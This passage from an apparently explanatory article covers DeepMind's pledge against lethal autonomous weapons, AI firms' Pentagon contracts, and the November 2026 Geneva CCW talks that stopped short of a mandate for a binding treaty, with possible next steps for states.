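The 2026 agreement brings DeepMind closer to breaking the pledge than anything Google did before. DeepMind pledged as an organisation not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and it develops the models that Google supplies. If the Pentagon used one to choose and attack people, DeepMind would have broken the terms of its pledge. Nobody has shown that this has happened. But if Google cannot veto such a use and the work is on secret networks, DeepMind cannot reliably keep its pledge or even learn that it has broken it. According to Turner, Hassabis maintained that Google's AI principles "haven't changed".

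Anthropic lost a customer by refusing, and may have delayed the Pentagon while it replaced Claude. The refusal is not known to have stopped a weapon, since the Pentagon denied planning to use Claude in a fully autonomous one. The Pentagon would have found the limit much harder to reject if all four companies with the 2025 contracts had insisted on it, because few other American companies had models as good and it could hardly have turned to Chinese ones. But OpenAI, Google and xAI were willing to sell on easier terms, so the Pentagon never had to choose between accepting the limit and going without the best AI.

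### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The researchers' 2015 letter asked for a law that would bind every supplier. Governments have discussed one since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 members that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Decisions require consensus, so any member can block one.

From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts worked on "a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted by the campaigners' coalition Stop Killer Robots, 2026). The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), which is based on the conference documents, summarises the report. The experts' definition of a lethal autonomous weapon resembles the pledge's, but it expressly excludes attacks in which a person has set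 the specific target and the timing. The definition would therefore probably exclude a drone that follows a tank its operator has marked, but it would cover one sent to look for tanks in a valley.

The elements call for a responsible human chain of command, limits on the types of target and on where and for how long a weapon operates, and a way to switch it off where feasible. They also state that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, objected that the experts had mostly restated existing law. The experts had not agreed to ban weapons that target people, or even those whose behaviour nobody can predict.

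Most governments wanted to go further. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge the CCW's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The members met in Geneva from 16 November with several proposals to consider. Løvold (2026) attributes one to Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador, in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

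| Proposal | Result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states | Draft of a binding protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Draft of a binding protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted | Text whose legal status is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States argued that governments could apply a non-binding document at once and revise it as technology changed. It also said that autonomous functions, used properly, could reduce the danger to civilians, much as the roboticist Ronald Arkin had argued. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia considered existing law sufficient and raised procedural objections.

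Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, described the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). He wrote that a clear majority had supported negotiating a protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft no longer included a promise of a protocol, but the experts were still to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to those words. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

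Løvold's account of who objected to which word depends partly on what delegates told him about a closed meeting, and the final document does not name the states that objected. News organisations support the main point. Jurist names the United States and Russia among the states whose opposition prevented treaty negotiations, and ABC News reports that the conference "softened" its agreement and made no commitment to binding rules.

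Governments and campaigners disagreed about how much the conference had achieved. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired it, called the new mandate "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Tegmark called the outcome an empty agreement. The new mandate goes further than the old one, because the experts must now write a full text rather than only collect its elements. But they have 20 days of meetings over two years, fewer than the seven states had wanted in 2027 alone, and they must decide by consensus whether to recommend a binding protocol.

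### What states may do next

The experts will meet from 1 to 5 March 2027 and again from 30 August to 3 September. They will report to the CCW's members in 2028. If the experts recommend a binding protocol, the members must still adopt it by consensus, and it will bind only the states that choose to join. States adopted the CCW's ban on blinding laser weapons in 1995, before anyone had used such weapons in war, and 111 states were party to it in May 2026.

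Tegmark and Løvold want governments to negotiate outside the CCW, as some have done before. When the CCW failed to ban landmines in the 1990s, a group of states led by Canada wrote their own treaty and opened it for signature in 1997. Norway led a similar effort on cluster bombs in 2008. The UN General Assembly can also start negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

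A treaty without the main military powers would probably have fewer members than the October vote suggests. The 163 governments asked for negotiations within the CCW, and some may not want a treaty that leaves those powers out. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the conference as supporting or open to a binding agreement.

A ban can limit a weapon even if the major military powers stay out. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, but the global trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped, and most countries destroyed their stocks. The treaty was weaker where states felt threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because of Russia. Those countries would have strong reasons to keep autonomous drones if Russia had them.

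A ban outside the CCW could still help researchers in the countries that joined. An engineer there could refuse to build an autonomous weapon because it was illegal, and her employer could not legally give the job to a colleague. States that want such a ban do not have to wait for the experts' 2028 report, because the General Assembly can vote to begin negotiations at any annual session.
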